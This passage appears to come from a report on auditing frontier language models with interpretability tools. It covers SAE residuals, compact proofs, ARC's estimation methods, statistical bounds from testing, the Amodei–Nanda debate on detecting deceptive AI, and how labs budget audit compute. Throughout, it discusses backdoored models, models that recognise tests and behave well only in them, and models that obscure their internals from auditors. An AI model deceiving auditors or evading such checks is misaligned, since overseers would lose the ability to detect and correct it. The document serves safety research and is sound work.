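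These changes reflect two experienced teams' judgements about where their next year of work would do most good, not a controlled comparison of research programmes. Full decomposition may need more than a year. But both teams had strong reasons to want the older programme to succeed, which gives their judgement some weight.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Simpler tools may miss what an auditor most needs to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA describes what an activation contains but not how the model computes with it. They also say that a model might be unable to put some of its own information into words. For instance, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and be unable to name the trigger. An NLA trained from that model might also fail to identify the trigger, while a method that traced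 the computation could succeed.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers who think a complete account of a network is out of reach have misjudged the difficulty. He helped produce some of the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron, and he now thinks he misread it. In his view, most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things as well. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

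Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and a pole is roughly one of those directions.) In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

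If he is right, a lab could save the compute used to train an SAE by studying the model's own neurons. There would be no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model. The lab would still have to describe the neurons, check the descriptions and work out how the neurons interact. At a rate of 2 to 4 per cent, nobody would understand 20,000 to 40,000 of every million poles.

The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata says it depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion study in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that weak activations matter little overall, but the result is again an average, so it does not show that an auditor can ignore them. testingthewaters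 also notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether these methods work on models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

A small test of decomposition gives Cammarata some support. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict what each layer computes instead of reproducing an activation.

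The transcoders produced relevant features, including some for large numbers and some for odd and even ones. But the most influential feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in year 90. The neurons explained the comparison more clearly than this feature. This may be partly because Goodfire chose its features using a single starting year, and one task on a small, old model cannot show whether the result holds more generally.

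The case for reverse-engineering therefore supports funding research more strongly than it supports expanding next month's audit. The essay's estimates measure how many neurons people can describe, but describing neurons does not by itself find defects. A natural next step would be to give investigators these neuron descriptions for models with planted flaws and compare the results with those from NLAs, SAEs and black-box tools.

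### Does more compute find more flaws?

None of these experiments measures how often a complete audit finds the flaw at several compute budgets, though a few come close. The rise from 10–13 per cent to 42 per cent when Anthropic combined several investigations shows that more compute can help, but combining them also changed the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often NLA descriptions of the flawed model mentioned terms related to its motive. The count generally rose as the NLA trained, with a spike around the midpoint that they cannot explain. Because they counted terms on only nine prompts, their result doesn't show how often an auditor would have succeeded.

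The experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues already contain some of the missing information, because they ran every combination of tool and model 16 times. If $s$ of the 16 runs found the flaw, the chance that a random selection of $k$ runs includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{16-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{16}{k}$$

| Successful runs out of 16 | Chance with 1 run | With 4 runs | With 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
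| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 96% |
| 8 | 50% | 96% | over 99% |

Averaging these chances over all 56 models would give a rough performance profile for each tool without any new investigations. The average success rate alone is not enough, because a rate of 35.5 per cent could mean that about a third of runs succeed on every model, in which case eight runs per model would uncover nearly every secret. It could also mean that every run succeeds on a third of the models and no run succeeds on the rest, in which case repeating the audit would waste compute.

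In the published results, the agent using ordinary chat found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who had already tried ordinary chat would probably learn more about deference from Petri than from another round of chat, even though Petri has the lower average.

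Such a profile would still be optimistic, because it counts a flaw as found if the right answer appears anywhere among the guesses. Eight runs produce up to 80 guesses. In a real audit, auditors have to test each plausible one, and the compute for those tests grows with the number of runs.

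## What does the unexplained residual mean for a safety claim?

A feature's share of the variance depends on how often and how strongly it is active, not on how much harm it can do. So if a lab's tool explains 80 per cent of the variance, it does not follow that there is a 20 per cent chance of something dangerous in the rest.

Suppose a feature adds a contribution of length $s$ to the activation on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and nothing on the others. Its variance is

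$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

If the feature's contribution is as large as a typical activation's distance from the average, then $s^2$ equals the total variance, and the feature's share of it is about $p$. A feature active on one token in a million then accounts for about a millionth of the variance. An FVE of 0.999 leaves a thousandth of the variance unexplained, so an SAE with that score could omit a thousand such features. An SAE with an FVE of 0.8 could omit 200,000. To rule out even one omission by FVE alone, a lab would need a score above 0.999999. A feature a tenth as strong accounts for only a hundredth as much variance, so ruling out its omission would take an even higher score.

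Checking the error on each token helps somewhat. If the error is usually 20 per cent of the total variance, a missing feature of this strength raises it to about 120 per cent on the token where the feature is active. A lab computes these errors anyway, so it can list the tokens with the largest ones for almost no extra compute. The list will include harmless oddities, such as the starts of texts. It will also miss a feature with a tenth of the strength, which raises the error only from 20 to 21 per cent.

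A small residual also gives no information about the part that the tool does reproduce. If a dangerous feature in the dictionary is unlabelled or mislabelled, its contribution still counts as explained in the FVE.

### What is in the residual?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual directly, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They asked how much of the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ a simple linear rule could predict from the activation itself:

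$$e = Bx + n$$

Here $B$ is the best linear map from activations to errors, and $n$ is the part of the error that the map cannot predict. The map was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others, and it explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear rule explaining 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length.

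Missing features would produce a linear part of the error. If the features an SAE has not learned lie mostly in certain directions, the error is roughly the activation's component along those directions, which is a linear function of the activation. Larger dictionaries learn some of these features, and the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear part $n$ stayed about the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active features was fixed. It fell slightly in some other layers.

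It is possible to predict the linear part without understanding it. A linear rule that copies the activation predicts it perfectly without explaining it. A lab could raise its FVE by adding $Bx$ to the SAE's output, but this would give an auditor nothing more to interpret.

It is less clear what the nonlinear part consists of. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are modest. The nonlinear part could be the unstructured noise that Gao and colleagues suspected, or the effect of curvature that Zaher and colleagues described. Either way, both parts of the error raised the model's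 loss roughly in proportion to their size, so a lab cannot dismiss the nonlinear part as irrelevant to behaviour.

Spending more compute on the encoder, so that it searched for features instead of choosing them in one pass, cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a lab can use a small SAE to predict which tokens a large one is likely to reconstruct badly. If those tokens come from suspicious transcripts, a different kind of tool is probably a better use of compute than a larger SAE.

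The residual also limits how far researchers can trace the way a model arrived at an output. In Anthropic's attribution graphs, arrows show how features influence one another. Features do not reproduce each layer's output exactly, so the graph includes an error node for the difference at every layer and token. These nodes make the totals add up for the prompt under study, but arrows only lead out of them because nobody can explain what produced the error. An auditor tracing a decision backwards therefore cannot go past an error node.

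Suppose 70 per cent of the influence on an answer comes through features and 30 per cent through error nodes. The auditor can reasonably report that a certain feature contributed to the answer. To rule out other influences, such as a tendency to give answers that graders favour, the auditor would have to explain the other 30 per cent.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

An incomplete explanation can fully support a claim that something is present. To show that a model recognised a test or planned a rhyme, an auditor needs one true finding and a way to check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to badly translated training examples. They found those examples in the data, so the variance that their tool left unexplained does not weaken the finding. A false explanation can undermine a claim of presence, and to guard against that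 the auditor needs independent evidence rather than a higher FVE.

Claims of absence are much harder to support. Finding no sign of a hidden goal is evidence against one only to the extent that the audit would have detected it. The goal would have to show up in the activations the lab collected, the explanation would have to capture it, and someone reading the explanation would have to recognise it. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the audit would detect the goal only about 51 per cent of the time.

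The most ambitious plan for showing that something is absent from a model is enumerative safety. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check the list to establish that certain kinds of feature, such as those for deliberate deception, were absent. This works only if the list is complete.

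Current lists of features are far from complete. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Coverage would then be about 3 per cent, or nearer 1 per cent excluding features that never became active in testing. SAEs learn common concepts first, so they are more likely to cover deception in general, which is a common subject in text, than a secret trigger phrase that occurs in a handful of training examples.

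Even a complete list of features might not be enough to support a safety claim, because harm can come from a combination of features that each look innocent. For example, features that represent chemistry, helpfulness and the user being a researcher could together lead a model to give instructions for a poison. An auditor would have to check how features interact as well as what each one means, and 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs.

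### Guarantees from short proofs

Another way to deal with the residual is to assume that the model's unexplained parts do as much damage as they could. If the model still performs well under that assumption, nobody needs to know what those parts contain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used this idea to prove minimum levels of accuracy for very small language models.

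Their models read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This takes a lot of compute but doesn't require understanding how the model works, as a shorter proof does. The researchers found that each model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and that the model then copies the number it attends to most.

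The researchers used part of this account to reduce the number of cases, by proving that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three of the different values in the original, it must be right on the original too. That leaves fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of values. Shorter proofs use more of the account and replace parts of the model with simple approximations, assuming each time that the difference between the two does as much harm as possible.

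| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.9992 |
| Check only the simpler inputs | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 0.953 |
| Use the full account | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 0.702 |
| The same, without one refinement | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 0.349 |

The second proof uses about four million times less compute than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. Cutting compute another sixteenfold lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The models are just as accurate as before, so the guarantee falls only because the proof has to assume more.

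The refinement in the last row shows how understanding can replace compute. Suppose two parts of a model contribute $y$ and $1-y$ to a score, where $y$ is between 0 and 1, so the score is always 1. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 for both and can guarantee only a score of 0. If the proof first moves both $y$ terms into one part, they cancel, and it can guarantee 1. A step of this kind doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could guarantee, at about the same compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee, a shorter proof, or both.

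Worst-case errors accumulate in a proof. If 100 components each contribute an error of 0.01, randomly positive or negative, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 in case all the errors have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of their model at once, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't add up.

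*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce such proofs automatically, from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs many layers at once from a single set of features. If $\varepsilon_{l}$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_{l} \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_{l}$$

where $K$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the new error that the layer's own explanation introduces. With a new error of 0.01 per layer and $K = 2$, the bound after 20 layers is about 10,500. The paper's bounds are informative within a single layer of a small story-writing model, but not for the model as a whole.

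Part of $t_l$ arises because features interact, so an explanation that treats each feature separately is wrong wherever several of them act on the same neuron. The paper reduces this error with a penalty during training that pushes each neuron's input towards a single dominant feature. That feature's share of the input rose from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92 per cent when the reconstruction error rose by a quarter. So the penalty can make explanations easier to use in proofs with only a modest loss of accuracy. But the gap between one layer of a small model and a whole frontier model is enormous, and a proof also needs a formal definition of the behaviour it rules out, which nobody has for "misleads the user".

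### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, tries to calculate what a network will probably do instead of seeking a guarantee. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

A single neuron shows why a calculation can beat testing. Suppose its input follows a standard normal distribution, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating this by random sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples. ARC's method analyzes a whole network without running any inputs through it. It starts with the input distribution and calculates how the averages, correlations and, if necessary, finer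 details change from layer to layer.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on multilayer perceptrons, plain networks where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their best methods were more accurate than sampling with the same compute, over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases the error was over 100 times smaller. They also proved that for networks of fixed depth, under some technical conditions, the advantage grows in proportion to the width.

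The advantage over sampling also grew as the event became rarer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, so a tester would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

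The estimate is right only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third each have a probability of one in ten once the first has occurred, the true figure is $10^{-8}$, ten billion times higher than the estimate. A model that waits for an opportunity to do harm would link the conditions in this way, and the link might well lie in the part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof would have to account for that link, but an estimate omits it unless somebody finds it. For common events, a lab can test its explanation by comparing the estimate with ordinary samples, and a mismatch means that the explanation is missing something. The lab can't do this for events too rare to sample.

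The method is also far from ready for real models. Wu and colleagues used networks with random weights, and accuracy gets worse with depth. A talk on ARC's earlier research, *Low probability estimation*, reports that white-box methods also beat naive sampling in that work, but the team has since moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. ARC is looking for explanations that may be as large as the network itself and incomprehensible to people. It hopes that finding one will take about as much compute as training the model. ARC considers that a small amount to spend on avoiding catastrophe, but it would be far more compute than the audits described so far use.

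### What failure-free tests can show

An advantage of ordinary testing is that it runs the whole model, including everything in the residual, so a bound on how often the model fails does not depend on anyone's explanation of the model.

If a model fails at a rate $r$, the probability of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

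$$r \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a lab that runs 100,000 trials with no failure can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. A service that handles 10 million similar conversations a day could still have almost 300 daily failures.

The rule assumes that the lab notices every failure. If its detector catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. The rule also assumes that the lab fixed the number of trials in advance or used a test that remains valid no matter when the lab stops.

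A lab would need 3 billion trials to get the bound below one in a billion. At 1,000 tokens each, on the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, these trials would take $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 0.6 per cent of a training run of $10^{26}$. Finding 3 billion realistic and varied test conversations, and checking the answers, would be much harder than supplying the compute.

The bound applies only to the kind of input the lab tested. If no type of conversation is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most ten times the rate in the test. If some real conversations have no counterpart in the test, the test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. The extreme case is a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, because its behaviour then depends on the feature that separates test conversations from real ones.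 White-box methods cannot supply the bound, but a lab can use them to measure or suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and so check whether its tests look like real use to the model.

### How much should a clean audit reassure anyone?

A lab that has an estimate of how often its audit finds defects can work out what a clean result is worth. Let $p$ be the probability of a serious defect before the audit, $D$ the probability that the audit finds it if it exists, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm on a sound model. After a clean audit, the probability of a defect is

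$$\frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The best split of 100 units of compute in the earlier worked example caught about 53 per cent of defects. If the prior probability of a defect is 10 per cent and there are no false alarms, a clean result lowers that probability to 0.047/0.947, or about 5 per cent.

| Share of defects the audit catches | Probability of a defect after a clean audit |
|---|---|
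| 10% | 9.1% |
| 53% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Repeating the audit may not help. If a second audit has an independent 53 per cent chance of finding the defect, another clean result lowers the probability that the defect is present from 5 per cent to 2.4 per cent. If the second audit uses the same tools and misses the same things, the probability stays at 5 per cent.

The lab learns much more from an alarm than from a clean result. Suppose the audit also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. A clean result still lowers the probability of a defect only from 10 to about 5 per cent, but an alarm raises it to 54 per cent, and the lab can then investigate the specific problem. Partial explanations are therefore more useful for finding defects than for showing that there are none.

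These calculations are only as accurate as the estimate of $D$, which is close to a guess for the most worrying defects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers cannot test whether a detector would catch real strategic deception, because they have no examples that they are reasonably confident are genuine. They can test on models with planted flaws instead, but a model trained to keep a secret may differ internally from one that developed its own reasons to deceive. A lab should therefore report a range. With a prior of 10 per cent and $D$ anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, the probability of a defect after a clean audit is between 2 and 9 per cent. The prior is also a matter of judgement.

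### Can interpretability reliably find a deceptive model?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability could eventually work like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected this to take five to ten years and set Anthropic the nearer goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His main argument is that behaviour is poor evidence when testing for deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is of little use.

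Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) replies that this holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share the view he criticises. He agrees that a clever model could fake good behaviour, but points out that interpretability tools also have errors, miss things and lack any ground truth to check them against, and that a capable model might learn to make its internal workings harder to read. He doubts that either approach can currently give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people. He thinks proving a negative is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent, or even 99.99 per cent, of a model would be enough.

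One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. This would remove the residual instead of bounding it, but the model would be less capable. Reconstructions at a single layer already made GPT-4 much worse at predicting text, and replacing every layer would presumably do more damage. Another reader objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry more information than its labels suggest, for example in the exact strengths of its features, so a model rebuilt from features might still do things that nobody understood.

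Another reply is that an audit doesn't have to prove a negative. The argument is that models close to having good values will tend either to help make their successors safer or to deceive people about it, so a lab needs to know only whether the overall level of deception is high and whether it is rising. That would be much easier to measure. But the argument rests on a speculative claim about how models develop, and the lab would still need a measure that works on models unlike those it was calibrated on. Nanda says he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

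Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda acknowledges that Amodei never quite said interpretability was the only reliable path, and Amodei writes that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter". They differ mainly on how far interpretability can go. Results since 2025 favour Nanda's view of what the tools can do now, since white-box methods have explained some puzzling behaviour but have not consistently found planted flaws. Those results don't settle a forecast that runs to 2030 at the earliest. Even if Anthropic met its 2027 goal, finding "most" problems would not justify a claim that a model has none. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a problem and an audit would detect it 90 per cent of the time, a clean audit still leaves a chance of about 1 in 90 that the problem is there.

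Unreliable evidence can still strengthen a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of serious defects and a white-box audit misses 70 per cent. How much the second adds depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| Overlap between the two methods | Defects that both miss | Probability of a defect after two clean results |
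|---|---|---|
| The white-box audit finds nothing new | 40% | 4.3% |
| The methods are independent | 28% | 3.0% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 10% | 1.1% |

A weak method that fails in different cases from the lab's other methods can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats what the lab already knows. White-box methods may fail in different cases because, as another reader of Nanda's post noted, companies work hard to make a model's outputs look friendly but put less pressure of that kind on its internal activity. This advantage would shrink if labs also began training models to look good on white-box tests.

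A safety case also has to persuade people outside the lab, and the same discussion raises some doubt about whether internal evidence alone could convince anyone that a model was deceiving its developers. A lab that finds something suspicious in a model's activations should use it to design a behavioural test that others can repeat.

### How to word the claim

The wording of a safety claim should match the evidence behind it. The figures in the examples below are invented or come from the calculations above.

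| What the lab wants to claim | Wording the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| Something is present | "In 12 of 40 flagged transcripts, the model's activations referred to a grader. Suppressing this changed its answers in 9 of the 12." |
| A search found nothing | "We searched for 14 listed behaviours and found none. On test models with planted behaviours, the same procedure found 53 per cent of them." |
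| Failures are rare | "We saw no failures in 100,000 independent trials. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate of failures our detector can recognise is below 3 in 100,000 on inputs like these." |
| A defect is unlikely | "We put the probability of a serious defect at 2 to 9 per cent. This assumes 10 per cent before the audit and a detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent." |
| A failure rate has a proven limit | "For every input in this defined set, the attached proof shows that the model's accuracy is at least 95 per cent on average." |

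Only the last of these is a guarantee, and so far researchers can give one only for very small models. The others should come with a list of what the lab did not examine, such as layers it never read, languages it did not test and changes to the model since the audit. The lab can include the FVE in that list as a description of the tool. It should not claim in any version that "our tools explain 99.9 per cent of the model's activity, so it has no hidden goals", because the remaining thousandth of the variance could contain a thousand features of the kind the audit was meant to find.

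## How large should the audit budget be, and who should set it?

The closest published figure to an interpretability audit budget covers safety research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that safety research used about 6 per cent of the company's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July.

### What labs disclose

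The 6 per cent is a conservative estimate. Anthropic left out work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Safety made up about 12 per cent of the R&D that AI systems carried out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the 12 per cent as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, which is probably a misreading.

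Neither account gives a separate number for interpretability. If a lab used two-thirds of its compute for R&D, safety research at 6 per cent of that would take 4 per cent of the total, and interpretability audits would take an unknown part of that 4 per cent. The figure also covers a single week, so a large training run that week could have changed it considerably.

Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not show how much effort goes into it. Staff time may be scarcer than compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of its AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. If auditors narrow down their leads in a similar way, extra compute will increase the number of suspicious cases long before it increases the number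 that people review.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes it as 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years, for aligning superintelligent AI. This excluded compute secured later, so if OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 4 per cent of what it used over the four years.

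In May 2024, before the promised period ended, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to use the compute, after both of its leaders left. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share. OpenAI had not published regular figures that would have let outsiders notice a shortfall earlier.

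Anthropic states some of its safety goals as results instead of amounts of compute. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. The company finished this work in October 2026. That goal concerned misuse, but Anthropic's best-known interpretability goal, Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, is also a result. Such a goal leaves the lab free to find a method that takes little compute, but it is only as useful as the test of whether it has been met, and nobody has a list of a model's problems against which to check "most".

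### Rules for setting the amount

One way to set the budget is to reserve a fixed share of compute. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. It also proposed a monthly ceiling on risk and limits on the models labs may use for research.

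A fixed share of compute lets safety teams plan ahead and build tools before any particular release. Going from 6 per cent to a third would multiply safety compute by 5.5, although Bengio and colleagues' third includes spending other than compute and goals other than safety. On the invented curve with exponent −0.3, an increase of that size would remove about 40 per cent of the error above the floor.

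A quota rewards using compute whether or not the results are useful. A lab could have an NLA describe a billion tokens and count all the compute towards the quota even if nobody read the descriptions. It could also relabel research it would have done anyway as auditing. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable.

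A lab could instead spend a percentage of each model's training compute on auditing that model. For a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, 1 per cent is $10^{24}$, enough for about 15 large SAEs or for NLA descriptions of 10 billion tokens. The budget would then grow with the size of the model, which makes sense because larger models are harder to explain.

One weakness is that someone must decide what counts as a new model. If the lab trains the same model further with $10^{24}$ operations and calls the result a new release, the audit budget is $10^{22}$ operations. That is less than a sixth of the compute needed for one large SAE, even though the extra training may have changed the model's behaviour a lot. The budget also shrinks whenever the lab finds a more efficient way to train, even if the model is no easier to audit.

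A time window is easier for outsiders to check. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The company reportedly kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for only 24 hours. A fixed window favors labs that have their tools ready in advance and use methods that give useful results even if stopped early.

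But a window does not determine how much auditing a lab does. In 14 days, 100 H100 chips can perform at most about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, while 10,000 chips can perform 100 times as many. A lab could comply while leaving every chip idle. It could also begin the window with an early snapshot and keep training, so that the audit covers a model nobody will use. Labs also need some of the compute after release, for the incident investigations that Lindsey describes, and a lab that uses its whole audit budget before release will have none left for them.

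The remaining option is to require a certain level of evidence and spend as much compute as it takes to reach it. Anthropic reasons in nearly this way in its August 2026 risk report, but does not derive a budget. The report's claim that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four narrower claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes behind the current models, and the alignment assessment. Two of these claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two are that it is "somewhat unlikely". The audit therefore has to establish more or less depending on how strong the other evidence is.

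Suppose a lab's audits never raise false alarms, and the lab will release a model only if the probability of a serious defect after a clean audit is at most 1 per cent. The lab has the slow and quick methods from the earlier worked example, which together can catch at most 90 per cent of defects.

| Probability of a defect before the audit | Detection rate the audit needs | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
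| 10% | 91% | No amount is enough |
| 5% | 81% | 265 units |
| 2% | 51% | 90 units |

In the top row, the lab has to find better methods, gather other evidence, fix the model's training or not release the model. A budget set as a share of compute or a time window can run out without anyone having to make that choice. This is the best argument for basing release decisions on evidence. The phrase "whatever it costs" can also be misleading, because the lab may have no method that would work, however much compute it used.

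A lab can game this rule through its estimates. The prior probability is a matter of judgement, and lowering it from 5 to 2 per cent reduces the compute needed by two-thirds. A lab can also overstate its detection rate by testing on easy cases, such as the document-trained models of Sheshadri and colleagues. Somebody other than the lab should therefore choose the test cases.

The rules can work together. A lab needs a steady share of compute to build tools and a minimum window in which to use them, but neither should be the test of whether the model is safe enough to release. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy institute in Washington, proposes that when automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, policy should encourage companies to move resources from the risky work into spreading existing AI more widely or into research that makes further automation safer. This avoids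 a large permanent quota while risks are low, but it requires a reliable way to tell when the threshold has been passed, and a lab near the threshold has a reason to measure badly.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Any additional compute for safety has to be taken from another use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from research that makes AI more capable. Gan's model treats safety research as one activity and doesn't include audits separately, so it can't be used to determine how large an audit budget should be, but it is useful for thinking about what a larger budget would displace.

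The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, a lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. A regulator tries to minimise the probability that humans lose control of AI, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

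The probability of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right] e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the frontier model and $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which it improves. The term $h$ is the risk of having a model at that level for another month, and $k$ is the risk of each step forward, however long the step takes. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which scales down all later risk. With $s$ as safety's share of compute, the speed at which knowledge accumulates is proportional to

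$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

so half of the learning in the reference case happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. If the extra compute comes from customers at a constant rate, the limit on lost services allows safety's share to rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent. That nearly triples safety compute but speeds up learning by only 36 per cent.

Taking compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. The lab then spends longer at each level, which adds some risk, but under Gan's assumptions the benefit of slowing down is larger. A unit of safety compute reduces risk 25 per cent more when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers.

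But slower capability research also delays the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs that research and can give its compute to customers. How much the delay matters depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95 per cent, so every month of delay matters a lot and it is better to take the audit compute from customers. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45 per cent, delay matters little, and capability research is the better source. The two sources are equally good if customers would get 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff period.

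The threshold depends on the assumptions. If customers may lose 34.5 per cent of services instead of 11.5 per cent, it rises to 106.5 per cent, because customers with little compute left suffer more from each further cut. No share can exceed 100 per cent, so taking further compute from capability research would then always do less harm than taking it from customers.

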